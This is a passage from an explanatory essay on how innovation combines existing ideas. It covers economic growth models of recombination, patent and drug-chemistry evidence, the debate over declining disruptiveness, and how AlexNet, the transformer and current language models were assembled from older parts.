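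Researchers would also have to evaluate an enormous number of recipes. With 100 existing ingredients, adding one more creates about 10³⁰ new recipes. Jones answers that people can quickly discard bad recipes such as chicken ice cream, much as chess grandmasters ignore most possible moves, and that only the truly good ideas take time. But 10³⁰ recipes are too many to discard one at a time, so people have to reject whole groups, for example by ruling out chicken ice cream with any topping. This works only if similar recipes tend to be similarly good or bad, whereas Jones's derivation assumes that each recipe's quality is independent of the others'. He expects the result to hold if this similarity in quality fades quickly as recipes become more different, but he leaves this for later research.

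### Testing the model on patents

Kortum's model and Jones's imply different numbers of valuable new ideas per year. Both count an idea as valuable if it beats the best one so far. After K ideas have been tried, the next has about a one in K chance of doing so. In Kortum's model, K grows by a constant percentage each year, so the number of valuable ideas per year stays constant. This matched the data he had, in which US inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985. In Jones's model, most improvements are small, and the number per year has to keep rising to sustain growth.

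| Measure | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| US patents to US inventors | 1985 to 2019 | From about 40,000 to 186,000 a year |
| Breakthrough patents | 1900 to 1980 | About fourfold |
| Breakthrough patents | 1980 to 2002 | About eightfold |
| Academic publications | 1970 to 2020 | Up 3.3 to 4.4 per cent a year |

Changes in patent law may explain part of the increase after 1980. Jones therefore also used a measure by Bryan Kelly and colleagues, which counts a patent as a breakthrough if its text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. He also found that patents increased between 1950 and 1990 in 121 of 129 fields. But that count includes patents by foreign inventors, and the number of breakthroughs was fairly flat from 1950 to 1980, as Kortum would have expected.

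The evidence over the whole century favours Jones, but it supports frequent small improvements more than combination. As he points out, the 2 in 2^N isn't essential, and the same growth would result if the number of draws multiplied equally fast for some other reason.

Jones's model also has a problem with competition between companies. With exponential draws, the best recipe beats the second best by the same amount on average, however good both become. The leader's percentage advantage therefore shrinks towards zero, and its profit margin and incentive to do research would shrink with it. Jones accepts that the model needs another explanation for lasting differences between companies.

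### Using AI to choose what to try

American productivity grew by 1.89 per cent a year from 1920 to 1970 but by only 0.40 per cent a year from 2004 to 2014, although the number of researchers had grown enormously. Economists say research has diminishing returns when each advance takes more effort than the last. In *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2019) asked whether AI could counteract this by predicting which combinations of existing ideas are worth trying. The company Atomwise, for example, uses AI to pick out molecules that might make good drugs, so chemists can concentrate on those.

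Their model has three steps:

1. The world has A ideas, but each researcher can use only A^φ of them, where φ is between 0 and 1. With φ at 0.5, that is 10 ideas out of 100, or 100 out of 10,000.
2. Those ideas form Z = 2^(A^φ) combinations.
3. Each researcher finds β × (Z^θ − 1) / θ new ideas, where β is a constant.

(This φ measures access to ideas and isn't the same as the one in Jones's model.) The important number is θ, which measures how well researchers can search the full set of combinations. As θ approaches zero, the formula in the third step becomes β × ln Z, the same logarithm that Jones found. Agrawal and colleagues compare this case to changing a known combination one component at a time. Better prediction raises θ. With φ at 0.5 and β at 1, each researcher finds:

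| Ideas in the world | Ideas a researcher can use | θ = 0 | θ = 0.1 | θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 7 | 10 | 62 |
| 400 | 20 | 14 | 30 | 2,046 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 69 | 10,230 | About 2 × 10¹⁵ |

Better prediction also makes teamwork more valuable. When θ is 0.1, two researchers who know ten ideas each, with none in common, find a total of 20 new ideas if they work separately and 30 if they pool what they know. When θ is zero, pooling makes no difference.

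If θ stays even slightly above zero, the growth rate eventually rises without limit. Agrawal and colleagues prevent this by assuming that θ falls to zero as the stock of ideas grows, reasoning that complexity eventually overwhelms any method of prediction. They say they like this assumption partly because it rules out unbounded growth. The model therefore can't be evidence that AI won't cause an explosion of ideas. They don't estimate how fast θ falls, so a boost from AI could last for years or for generations.

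Under their assumption, an improvement in θ speeds up growth for a time and leaves people richer, but the long-run growth rate returns to

λ × population growth rate / (1 − φ)

where λ again allows for duplicated work. AI can raise this rate only by increasing φ, for example by helping researchers find relevant papers. With λ at 1 and the population growing by 1 per cent a year, raising φ from 0.5 to 0.6 lifts growth from 2 to 2.5 per cent.

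A later version in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth* (Oettl, 2026) divides research into choosing a question, having an idea, designing a solution and testing it. AI currently helps most with design, such as choosing among roughly 10⁶⁰ possible drug molecules. Testing a drug on patients can still take more than ten years and cost about $2 billion, but AI systems can test software on a computer and repeat the whole process thousands of times.

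Oettl multiplies the productivity of the four stages together and concludes that a bottleneck at any stage holds back the rest. But under multiplication, making design ten times as productive makes research as a whole ten times as productive, however slow testing is. Weitzman's equation describes a testing bottleneck better, because in it additional candidates eventually produce almost no new ideas.

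### Distant ideas and nearby ones

Companies also have to decide whether to combine closely related ideas or ideas from different fields. For example, scientists sharpened the Hubble Space Telescope's blurred first images with existing algorithms later adopted for early medical screening. Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026), in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, modelled how AI affects this choice.

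In this model, distant combinations succeed less often but add more to knowledge. A company that succeeds has a monopoly until the next discovery replaces its product. AI makes success more likely at every distance, but helps distant combinations more. In the main simulation, automating half of the research tasks multiplies the success rate by about 1.6 at a distance of 1 and by about 4.5 at a distance of 3.

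Rivals benefit from AI too. A monopoly is worth

annual profit / (r + H)

where r is the interest rate and H is the rate at which new discoveries arrive. If both are 5 per cent a year, the monopoly is worth ten years' profit. If H rises to 20 per cent, it is worth only four. A distant discovery also opens up more opportunities for rivals, which attracts more of them and shortens the monopoly further. This drawback counts in proportion to H / (r + H), which rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the same example.

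AI can therefore push companies toward either nearer or more distant combinations. They turn to nearer ones if the extra help AI gives to distant research is smaller than the combined effect of faster discovery and new competitors. This reversal can happen only if distant discoveries give rivals more opportunities than nearby ones do.

| Simulation | Companies aim furthest when AI does | Growth of knowledge |
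|---|---|---|
| Main version | About 80% of research tasks | Rises throughout |
| Distant discoveries add more knowledge and open more opportunities, and rivals get in each other's way less | About 25% | Peaks when AI does about 70% |

The two peaks are so far apart that the model can't predict when a real industry would reach one. Bazzichi and colleagues chose the parameters for illustration and took AI's share of the work as given. The order of the peaks isn't certain either. They cite models by the economist Joshua Gans in which moderately capable AI favours nearby research and only highly capable AI favours distant research.

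In the model, companies choose combinations that are closer together than is best for society if each discovery adds less than about 172 per cent to the stock of knowledge, which is true of almost any real invention. This is because opportunities for rivals threaten the company that creates them but benefit everyone else.

### What limits growth in each model

| Model | What limits long-run growth | What could raise it |
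|---|---|---|
| Weitzman | Resources for testing ideas | More research spending or cheaper tests |
| Kortum | Growth in the number of researchers and the rarity of very good ideas | Faster growth in the number of researchers |
| Jones | The same, although researchers have far more recipes to draw on | Faster growth in the number of researchers |
| Agrawal and colleagues | Population growth and each researcher's access to ideas | Better access to existing ideas |
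| Bazzichi and colleagues | The cost of research, crowding among companies and short-lived monopolies | AI, though in some cases only up to a point |

None of these models has a shortage of combinations in the long run, but they differ in what research requires. In Weitzman's model, research uses part of society's output, and output grows with ideas, so even a constant workforce can sustain growth. In Jones's model, research requires people, and ideas don't produce more people. If companies could use their growing output to buy AI systems that did all the work of researchers, Jones's model could also sustain growth with a constant population, and growth would accelerate if φ were above zero.

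## What patent, drug and publication records show about recombination

Growth models can assume that inventors combine old ideas, but measuring how often they do requires records of real inventions. The US patent office has kept such records since 1790. Its examiners give each patent one or more codes for the technologies that make the invention new. Code 505/160, for example, covers measuring and testing devices that use superconductors above 30 kelvin. There are about 161,000 codes in 474 classes.

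### Patent codes as components

In *Invention as a Combinatorial Process*, Hyejin Youn and colleagues treated these codes as components and counted them in patents from 1790 to 2010. Suppose five patents have the codes A, AB, AB, CDE and E. They contain five different codes but only four different combinations, because AB appears twice. (A code on its own counts as a combination too.) The real records gave these results:

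| Measure | Share of patents |
|---|---|
| At least two codes, 1790–2010 | 77% |
| Only one code, nineteenth century | Nearly half |
| Only one code, by the end of the period | About 12% |
| A combination that no earlier patent had | About 60% |

New codes and new patents increased together until about 1870. After that, new codes became much rarer, while new combinations kept growing in proportion to patents.

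Codes are an imperfect substitute for components, though. They cover only what is new about an invention, so a patent with one code can describe a machine with hundreds of parts. When examiners create a code, they also assign it to any older patents that already had the feature, so a code created in 1990 can first appear on a patent from 1850.

This keeps the categories consistent over two centuries, but it also makes many technologies look older than they are. About 150,000 codes had appeared by the late nineteenth century. Only about 11,000 have appeared since, which seems too few to count all the new technologies of that period, including aircraft, electronics and genetic engineering. The slowdown after 1870 may be real, but its size depends on how examiners defined their categories.

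The 60 per cent figure is also weak evidence of originality, because 161,000 codes allow about 13 billion possible pairs, and a patent that adds one minor code to a familiar set counts as a new combination. The other 40 per cent is more surprising, because inventors combining codes at random would almost never repeat an earlier set exactly. They must be returning to combinations they know work.

Two of Youn's co-authors, Deborah Strumsky and José Lobo, used the codes to separate the sources of novelty in more detail. They also found that combination had dominated and that wholly new technologies were rare. But they found that the reuse of existing technologies had risen steadily and had recently overtaken recombination as the main source of novelty. Youn and colleagues found a constant 60 per cent partly because they fitted a straight line to running totals, which are slow to reflect recent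 changes.

### Chemical groups in anti-allergic drugs

In 2013, Ufuk Akcigit, William Kerr and Tom Nicholas also measured recombination with patent classes, so their results depend on the patent office's categories. Teng's *Innovation through Recombination* (2025) used chemistry instead. Most drugs are small molecules made of a carbon backbone and several functional groups, clusters of atoms that largely determine how the molecule behaves in the body. Paracetamol, for example, has two functional groups attached to a ring of carbon atoms.

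Teng used an algorithm to list the functional groups in 13,786 anti-allergic drugs from 310 companies, and found 1,044 different groups. A drug counted as novel if it contained a group that no earlier drug in the data had, and as a recombination if it combined known groups in a way that was new to the company.

| Type of new drug | 1990 | 2010 | 1990–2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | 20% | 8% | 13% |
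| Recombination | 68% | 82% | 79% |
| Refinement of the company's own combination | 12% | 10% | 8% |

Companies patented about 650 of these drugs a year throughout the period, so recombination made up for the shortage of new groups.

The 79 per cent includes combinations that another company had already patented. If a combination has to be new to the whole market, the share falls to 65 per cent. The method also ignores the backbone, so a drug that attaches old groups to a new backbone counts as a refinement. Part of the fall in novelty could come from the database, which has little information from before 1985, so some groups that looked new in 1990 may have been older.

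Drugs with new groups were also worth more. Among drugs that reached clinical trials, patents on those with new groups raised companies' share prices more and received more citations. The 13 per cent of drugs that were novel may therefore account for more than 13 per cent of the industry's progress.

The data also provide a small test of whether having more components leads to explosive growth. Companies that had used twice as many functional groups patented about twice as many drugs over the next five years. Doubling the number of groups roughly quadruples the number of possible pairs, so companies benefited from having more components, but by much less than the increase in pairs would suggest.

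Teng also estimates that without recombination, growth would fall by 80 per cent at first and eventually to zero. This estimate comes from a model fitted to the data, whereas the 79 and 13 per cent figures are counts. In the model, a group that is new to one company is increasingly likely to be one that another company already had. Groups that are new to every company therefore become rarer, and without recombination nothing else in the model can sustain growth. The estimate would no longer hold if chemists discovered a reaction that gave them a fresh supply of groups.

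### When unusual combinations succeed

According to Bazzichi and colleagues, Lee Fleming found in 2001 that inventions using unfamiliar components or combinations were less useful on average but varied more in usefulness, so they included more failures and more breakthroughs. A company that can afford many attempts and drop the failures may still benefit from such inventions, as in Baldwin and Clark's calculation for modules.

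In 2013, Brian Uzzi and colleagues examined which journals 17.9 million scientific papers cited together. Papers that cited mostly very conventional pairs of journals, but also a few unusual pairs, were about twice as likely as the average paper to be among the most cited.

Kim, Cerigo and colleagues (2015), in *Technological novelty profile and invention's future impact*, tested the same idea on patents. They scored each pair of codes by how often it occurs compared with chance:

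score = (observed − expected) / standard deviation

In one of their examples, there are 41 patents. Code A appears on 20 and code B on 16, but only one patent has both. Random pairing would put both codes on 20 × 16 / 41 = 7.8 patents, with a standard deviation of 1.6, so the score is

(1 − 7.8) / 1.6 ≈ −4.3

which makes the pair very unusual. Patents with mostly conventional pairs and an unusual addition received more citations over the next five years. Kim and colleagues also found that most new combinations contain familiar pairs, which is another reason not to read too much into the 60 per cent.

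Citation counts partly reflect the size of a patent's audience. A patent with a conventional core belongs to an established field, where more people are likely to cite it, so an equally good invention in a new field could receive fewer citations. In 2015, Sarah Kaplan and Keyvan Vakili measured novelty separately from value. As Bazzichi and colleagues summarize their results, patents that started new topics usually came from searching familiar areas, while broader combinations were associated with economic value.

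An invention can also be important without combining distant fields. The patent for recombinant DNA, the technique behind genetic engineering, has 24 codes, 20 of them in the same class.

### Whether ideas are getting harder to find

A steady supply of new combinations doesn't guarantee steady progress. In 2020 Nicholas Bloom and colleagues published the best-known evidence of diminishing returns to research. They defined

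research productivity = growth rate / number of researchers

Engineers have doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years since the early 1970s, but by the 2010s each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity also fell sharply in agriculture and medical technology.

These results depend on measuring progress as a percentage. Doubling the 2,300 transistors on Intel's first processor meant adding 2,300 more, while doubling a chip with 2 billion means adding 2 billion. If we counted transistors added per researcher, productivity would have risen enormously. Percentages are the right measure for economic growth, because economists want to explain a constant growth rate. But they don't show whether researchers are having fewer ideas or each idea adds a smaller percentage to a much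 larger total.

Work by Teresa Fort and colleagues in 2025 supports the second explanation. According to Teng, they found that researchers produce more patents than before, but that the same amount of patenting goes with less growth in output. This fits the rising flow of patents that Jones used to test his model, and it suggests that combinations can remain plentiful while each contributes less.

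### The dispute over disruptiveness

In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in Nature that papers and patents had become much less "disruptive". They used the CD (consolidation-disruption) index, which is based on how later works cite a paper and its references:

CD = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

- a is the number of later works that cite the paper but none of its references.
- b is the number that cite both.
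- c is the number that cite only its references.

If these numbers are 5, 2 and 3, the paper scores 0.3. A score of 1 means that everyone who cites the paper cites none of the older work it built on, and −1 means that they all cite both. Park and colleagues found that average scores had dropped by around 90 per cent, to nearly zero (Curry and Waltman, 2026, *Disruption eruption*).

In August 2026 Nature published a critique by Vincent Holst and colleagues. If a database is missing a paper's references, b and c are both zero, and the paper gets the maximum score of 1 as soon as anyone cites it. According to The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all*, about 970,000 papers and 142,000 patents had that score, most of them because they seemed to have no references. In a random sample that Holst and colleagues checked, 93 per cent of the papers and 98 per cent of the patents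 did have references.

Such errors were more common for older work, which could produce a decline by itself. Suppose 10 per cent of one year's papers score 1 by mistake and the rest average zero, so the overall average is 0.1. If better records later reduce the errors to 1 per cent, the average drops by 90 per cent even though the papers are just as disruptive as before.

The two sides disagree about how much of the decline remains after correction. VUB, the Brussels university where Holst works, reports that almost all of it disappears. Vincent Ginis, who led the research, adds that this doesn't show that science is becoming more groundbreaking. INSEAD, the business school where Park works, reports that he and his colleagues still found a large decline when they used the critics' own data and model. They also complained that one in five works in those data was not research, such as editorials,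 obituaries and children's books, which often have no references in the first place.

Park and colleagues had already tried to correct for the problem in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025). They estimated that having no recorded references raises a paper's score by 0.69. After allowing for this, papers from 1969 scored only about 0.013 lower than papers from 1945. Missing references on 2 papers in 100 would change the average by about as much, so the result is very sensitive to small differences between databases.

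Longer reference lists also distort the scores, a problem that Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025) call citation inflation. If a later paper has a 1 per cent chance of citing any given reference, the chance that it cites at least one is about 10 per cent for a list of 10 and about 39 per cent for a list of 50. Disruptiveness scores therefore fall as reference lists grow, even if nothing else changes. After correcting for this, Petersen and colleagues found that disruptiveness may have risen between 2005 and 2015.

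The best support for a decline comes from studies that don't use citations. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026) lists evidence from the text of patents, the sound of music and the rate at which new firms displace old ones, and finds that it consistently shows a decline. Many of the other studies it lists use citations, so they may share the same faults.

Outsiders can't easily settle the matter, because Park and colleagues relied partly on Web of Science, a commercial database that they weren't allowed to share. In October 2026, Curry wrote in *Meta Morsels 3* that the dispute was not yet fully resolved but showed signs of a possible compromise. Some decline may remain after the corrections, but the original figure of 90 per cent is no longer a reliable estimate.

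Larrègue and Gingras (2026) raise a more basic objection in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*. The combinatorial account gives a reason to agree. Engineers who built on the triode amplifier also needed to know about the triode. If they had cited both, the amplifier would have scored as consolidating, even though it made broadcasting possible. When old technologies stay in use as parts of new ones, we should expect the new ones to score low.

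A field can progress rapidly while its patents score as less disruptive. One study in the 2026 list found that patents in nearly all branches of AI became less disruptive over the two decades to 2020, even though deep learning transformed the field during those years.

### AI and the range of scientific topics

AI could help scientists find combinations of distant ideas, or it could draw them towards the same few problems. Hao, Xu and colleagues looked for both effects in 41.3 million natural science papers from 1980 to 2025 (*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Nature, 2026). They used a language model to identify the papers that used AI methods, 0.75 per cent of the total.

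Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations. This may be partly because more productive scientists adopt new tools sooner. The advantage remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, but they acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect.

To measure the range of topics, they converted each paper's title and abstract into a vector, as Koschnick did with book titles. They then took random batches of papers and measured the distance from the centre of each batch to its farthest paper. The median distance was 4.63 per cent shorter for papers that used AI. The AI papers were also more concentrated on particular problems. Later papers that cited the same AI paper were 22 per cent less likely to cite each other.

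The 4.63 per cent is a difference between two groups of papers, though people often describe it as a narrowing of science over time. Science as a whole could have covered more topics every year while AI papers covered a smaller range than the rest. Some of the difference may come from vocabulary, because abstracts that mention neural networks resemble each other even if one is about tumours and another about earthquakes. Most of the papers used methods that came before large language models, so the result is weak evidence about the AI systems of late 2026.

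Hao and colleagues found that AI use was concentrated in areas with plenty of data, while a topic's popularity and funding priority made almost no difference. This suggests that AI might widen research if it supplied data where there had been little. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, studied such a case with Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. After its release, basic research on proteins whose shapes had been unknown rose by 15 to 40 per cent relative to research on proteins with known shapes. They found no sign so far that early-stage drug development had also moved towards these proteins.

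## The rise of deep learning as a combination of older parts

In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won an image recognition contest by a wide margin. Most of its parts were years or decades old.

A neural network turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as the probability that the photograph shows a leopard. Its units are arranged in layers. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a simple function to it and passes the result to the next layer. A training program sets the weights by running the network on examples, measuring its errors and adjusting every weight slightly in the direction that reduces them. Deep learning means training networks with many layers.

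### What AlexNet was made of

| Part | Earlier history | What it contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional layers | Kunihiko Fukushima, 1980; Yann LeCun's group, 1989 | Far fewer weights to learn |
| Backpropagation | Seppo Linnainmaa, 1970; popular for neural networks from 1986 | A fast way to work out how each weight affects the error |
| Rectified linear units | Fukushima, 1969; Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton, 2010 | Faster training |
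| Graphics processors | CUDA, 2007 | Training in days |
| ImageNet | Fei-Fei Li's group, 2009 | 1.2 million labelled photographs |
| Dropout | Hinton's group, 2012 | Less memorizing of the training examples |

A convolutional layer slides the same small filters across the whole image, because an edge looks much the same wherever it appears. AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters with 363 weights each, about 35,000 in total. If every unit in that layer had its own weight for every pixel value in the image, the layer would need roughly 40 billion weights.

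Backpropagation starts from the error in the output and works backward through the layers, calculating how much each weight contributed to that error. Testing AlexNet's 60 million weights one at a time would take 60 million runs of the network to make a single adjustment. Backpropagation gets the same information from one pass forward and one pass back.

A rectified linear unit outputs its input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The output of older units flattens out for large inputs, which slows learning. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) reports that a small test network reached a given training error six times as fast with rectified units as with older ones. At every training step, dropout switches off each unit in certain layers with probability one half, so no unit can rely on particular others.

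The contest had 1,000 categories, and an entry could make five guesses per photograph. AlexNet's guesses missed the right label 15.3 per cent of the time, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. AlexNet's result came from averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first trained on a larger set of 15 million images. A single network had an error rate of 18.2 per cent, which would still have won easily.

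Krizhevsky and colleagues also tested versions with parts removed or reduced:

| Change | Increase in error with one guess (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Removing one of the middle convolutional layers | About 2 |
| Using one graphics card and about half as many filters | 1.7 |
| Removing a step that evens out brightness | 1.4 |
| Not varying the colours of training images | Over 1 |
| Summarizing separate patches of the image instead of overlapping ones | 0.4 |

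On data from the 2010 contest, AlexNet's one-guess error was 8.2 percentage points lower than the best earlier result, so none of these parts explains the margin. The paper gives no figures for the parts that probably mattered most. It reports "substantial overfitting" when the network was trained without dropout, but doesn't measure dropout's effect on the error rate, and nobody could train the network without ImageNet or the graphics cards to measure theirs.

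Later designers dropped one of AlexNet's newest parts, the brightness step, after finding that it didn't help. Cireşan and colleagues had already won image contests in 2011 by running convolutional networks on graphics processors. AlexNet used the same combination on a much larger set of photographs, and added the methods that made it possible to train such a large network.

### Why it didn't happen in the 1990s

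By 1989, LeCun's group had trained a convolutional network with backpropagation to read handwritten digits, and its successors were reading bank cheques in the 1990s. Yet for two decades, according to *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations*, most computer vision researchers designed the features their programs looked for by hand and trained only the final step, which sorted images into categories.

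Lack of computing power is one explanation. By a rough count, training AlexNet took 5 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. The world's fastest computer in 1993 could do about 6 × 10¹⁰ a second, so it would have needed

5 × 10¹⁷ / (6 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 8 million seconds

or about three months, for a single attempt. A workstation doing ten million operations a second would have needed about 1,600 years.

The data didn't exist either. Until shortly before ImageNet, sets of labelled images typically had tens of thousands of pictures. ImageNet itself combined photographs from the web, categories from WordNet (a dictionary database begun in 1985) and the work of people hired through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which opened in 2005.

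Another explanation is that too few people believed in neural networks or would pay for them. Rectified units and dropout need no special hardware, so researchers could have tried them in 1990. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes how Andrej Karpathy rebuilt LeCun's 1989 network and trained it with modern methods like these, which cut its error rate by 60 per cent without making it larger. Disbelief also delayed the collection of training data, since reviewers turned down Li's early grant applications for ImageNet.

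But LeCun's group believed in neural networks and had the backing of AT&T Bell Labs, one of the best-funded laboratories in the world, and it still couldn't build a network that recognized a thousand kinds of object in photographs. AlexNet did so within three years of ImageNet's release. Most of the delay was therefore due to a lack of data and computing power. Belief in neural networks explains which researchers were ready to use both when they became available, and more of it might have led someone to build a large dataset a few years sooner.

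Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who has long disputed who deserves credit for deep learning, says in *Deep Learning* (2019) that his Munich laboratory published many of the field's key ideas even earlier, in 1990 and 1991. If he is even partly right, the field needed other things more than new ideas for the next twenty years.

### The transformer

Before 2017 the best translation programs were mostly recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time and carry forward a summary of the words so far. A graphics processor can't start on the fiftieth word until it has finished the forty-ninth, so it can't do much of the work in parallel. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, which uses attention instead of recurrence.

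Attention lets each word draw information directly from the others. For every word, the network calculates three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares a word's query with every key to get scores, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses these to average the values:

output = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) × V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, d is the length of each query, and softmax turns scores into weights. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 67, 24 and 9 per cent. Dividing by √d keeps the scores moderate. If d is 64, these scores would be 16, 8 and 0 without the division, so the first word would get 99.97 per cent of the weight and the network would learn very slowly.

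Most of the other parts came from recent work:

| Part | Where it came from | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues, 2014, as an addition to a recurrent network | Connects distant words |
| Residual connections | Kaiming He and colleagues, 2015, for recognizing images | Add a layer's input to its output, so that signals survive many layers |
| Layer normalization | Jimmy Ba and colleagues, 2016 | Keeps signals within a steady range |
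| Adam | Diederik Kingma and Ba, 2014 | Adjusts how much each weight changes in training |
| Byte-pair encoding | Philip Gage, 1994, for compressing data; Rico Sennrich and colleagues, 2015, for translation | Splits rare words into common pieces |

Vaswani and colleagues added the division by √d, parallel attention calculations called heads, and a signal made of sine waves that marks each word's position. Their most important change, though, was removing recurrence. Others had used attention without recurrence for simpler tasks, but this was the first translation system to rely entirely on attention. Arthur expects a design that has grown complicated to give way to a simpler principle, and the transformer fits that pattern well.

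Without recurrence, the network can process all the words of a training sentence at once. For short texts it also does less arithmetic. An attention layer needs about n² × w operations for n words, where w is the number of values representing each word, while a recurrent layer needs about n × w². With w at 512, attention needs about a tenth as many operations as recurrence for 50 words, but about ten times as many for 5,000.

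The paper's tests on English-to-German translation used BLEU, a score for how closely a translation matches human ones:

| Version | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Standard | 25.8 |
| Two layers instead of six | 23.7 |
| No dropout | 24.6 |
| One attention head instead of eight | 24.9 |
| Learned position signals instead of sine waves | 25.7 |
| Larger network, trained for three times as many steps | 26.4 |

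The sine waves made almost no difference, but using several heads clearly helped. The table has no test without residual connections or normalization, so it doesn't show how much those borrowed parts contributed. In the main comparison with other systems, a better arrangement let the standard transformer beat the best earlier group of networks by 27.3 to 26.4 with about one twenty-third of the computing power.

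### Where the parts of current models came from

The companies with the strongest models of 2026 publish little about their designs, so the best records come from open models. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, traced 36 methods behind two such models from 2024, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He looked only at pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text.

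Companies developed 29 of the 36 methods, and universities developed the other seven. The oldest, a way of dividing work within a graphics chip, comes from a 2014 program for simulating combustion. Thirteen of the methods perform the same calculation as before but faster, with less memory or across more chips. For example, FlashAttention calculates attention while reading and writing memory less often. The list includes only successful methods that the developers acknowledged, so it leaves out failed combinations.

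Many leading models, including several of Google's Gemini models, are mixtures of experts. Some of their layers contain many blocks of weights, called experts, and a small network sends each word to a few of them. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for each word. Robert Jacobs, Hinton and two colleagues published the basic idea in 1991. Noam Shazeer and colleagues used it in very large language networks in early 2017, a few months before Shazeer co-wrote the transformer paper. By 2020, Google had combined mixtures of experts with the transformer.

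After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards instead of examples to copy. On mathematics and programming tasks, a computer can check the answers. In one common method, the model writes several solutions to a problem, say eight. If two are correct and earn a reward of 1 each, and the other six earn 0, the average reward is 0.25. Training then makes the two correct solutions more likely, in proportion to 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and the six wrong ones less likely, in proportion to 0.25.

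In 1992, Ronald Williams published the underlying mathematics for training neural networks with reinforcement learning. OpenAI introduced a more stable version in 2017, and DeepSeek simplified it in 2024 by comparing a model's answers to the same question with one another. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, showed how much reinforcement learning could improve reasoning.

Such training needs a model that already succeeds sometimes. If the model solves a problem once in a million attempts, eight attempts will almost never earn a reward. If it solves the problem once in ten attempts, eight attempts will earn at least one reward 57 per cent of the time. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that reinforcement learning began to work partly because pretrained models had become good enough to get some rewards. This old method needed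 a trained model as a component.

### Whether scale did the work

The main rival to this history is that combinations mattered little, and AI improved because developers used ever more computing power and data. Ho and colleagues tested this on more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months, with a likely range of 5 to 14. Between 2014 and 2023 this amounts to a factor of about 22,000. But the computing power that developers used grew about a million-fold, so its share of the total, measured in logarithms, is

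log(1,000,000) / log(1,000,000 × 22,000) ≈ 58%

A second calculation, based on how well the models predicted text, credited scaling with 60 to 95 per cent of the improvement and methods with 5 to 40 per cent. Such shares are hard to interpret when methods and computing power help each other. Take these invented test scores:

| | Little computing power | Much computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 10 | 30 |
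| New method | 12 | 60 |

The score rises by 50 points in total. If the computing power comes first, it adds 20 points and the method then adds 30. If the method comes first, it adds 2 points and the computing power then adds 48. Ho and colleagues' second calculation averages each contribution over such orders, which here gives computing power 34 points, or 68 per cent of the rise. But without the new method, the extra computing power would have added only 20 points.

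Experiments suggest that the gains from different AI innovations can overlap. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with and without particular innovations. Most single changes saved less than half the computing power. Multiplying the savings together predicted a 21.7-fold gain over an older recurrent network, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. The transformer's advantage, however, grew with scale. The recurrent network needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

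Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to the larger scale of 2023:

| Change | Estimated saving in computing power | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| From recurrent networks to transformers | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Smaller changes | 2.6 times | 12% |

Together these give a gain of about 3,360 times, less than Ho and colleagues' figure of 22,000. About 88 per cent of the gain comes from two changes that are worth more at larger scales. For someone using only 10¹⁶ operations, a decade of better methods may have given a gain of about 20 times, less than the 32 times expected from better hardware.

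Progress in methods can therefore look fast even when nobody is inventing anything. If developers train the same mixture-of-experts transformer with more and more computing power, its advantage over the old recurrent network grows by about 63 per cent a year, while its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at about a factor of two.

The extrapolation is the study's weakest point. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that it extends results from small experiments across five orders of magnitude. Researchers have also spent far more effort tuning transformers than recurrent networks, so a well-tuned recurrent network might have scaled better. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests another reason for caution. Methods may favour large scale because developers who were scaling up looked for methods that did, and they might have found different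 ones if they had had less computing power.

Better data accounts for part of what these estimates credit to methods. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published in September 2026, Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author paired model designs from 2019 to 2025 with text collections from the same years. Newer data cut the computing power needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and newer designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. Much of the improvement in data came from better filtering, for example with a program that predicts which web pages will help a model learn. The models were small, and Patel and his co-author suggest that careful filtering may matter less for large ones. They also argue that much of the value of model research came from making larger training runs possible, which fits Barnett's thirteen methods.

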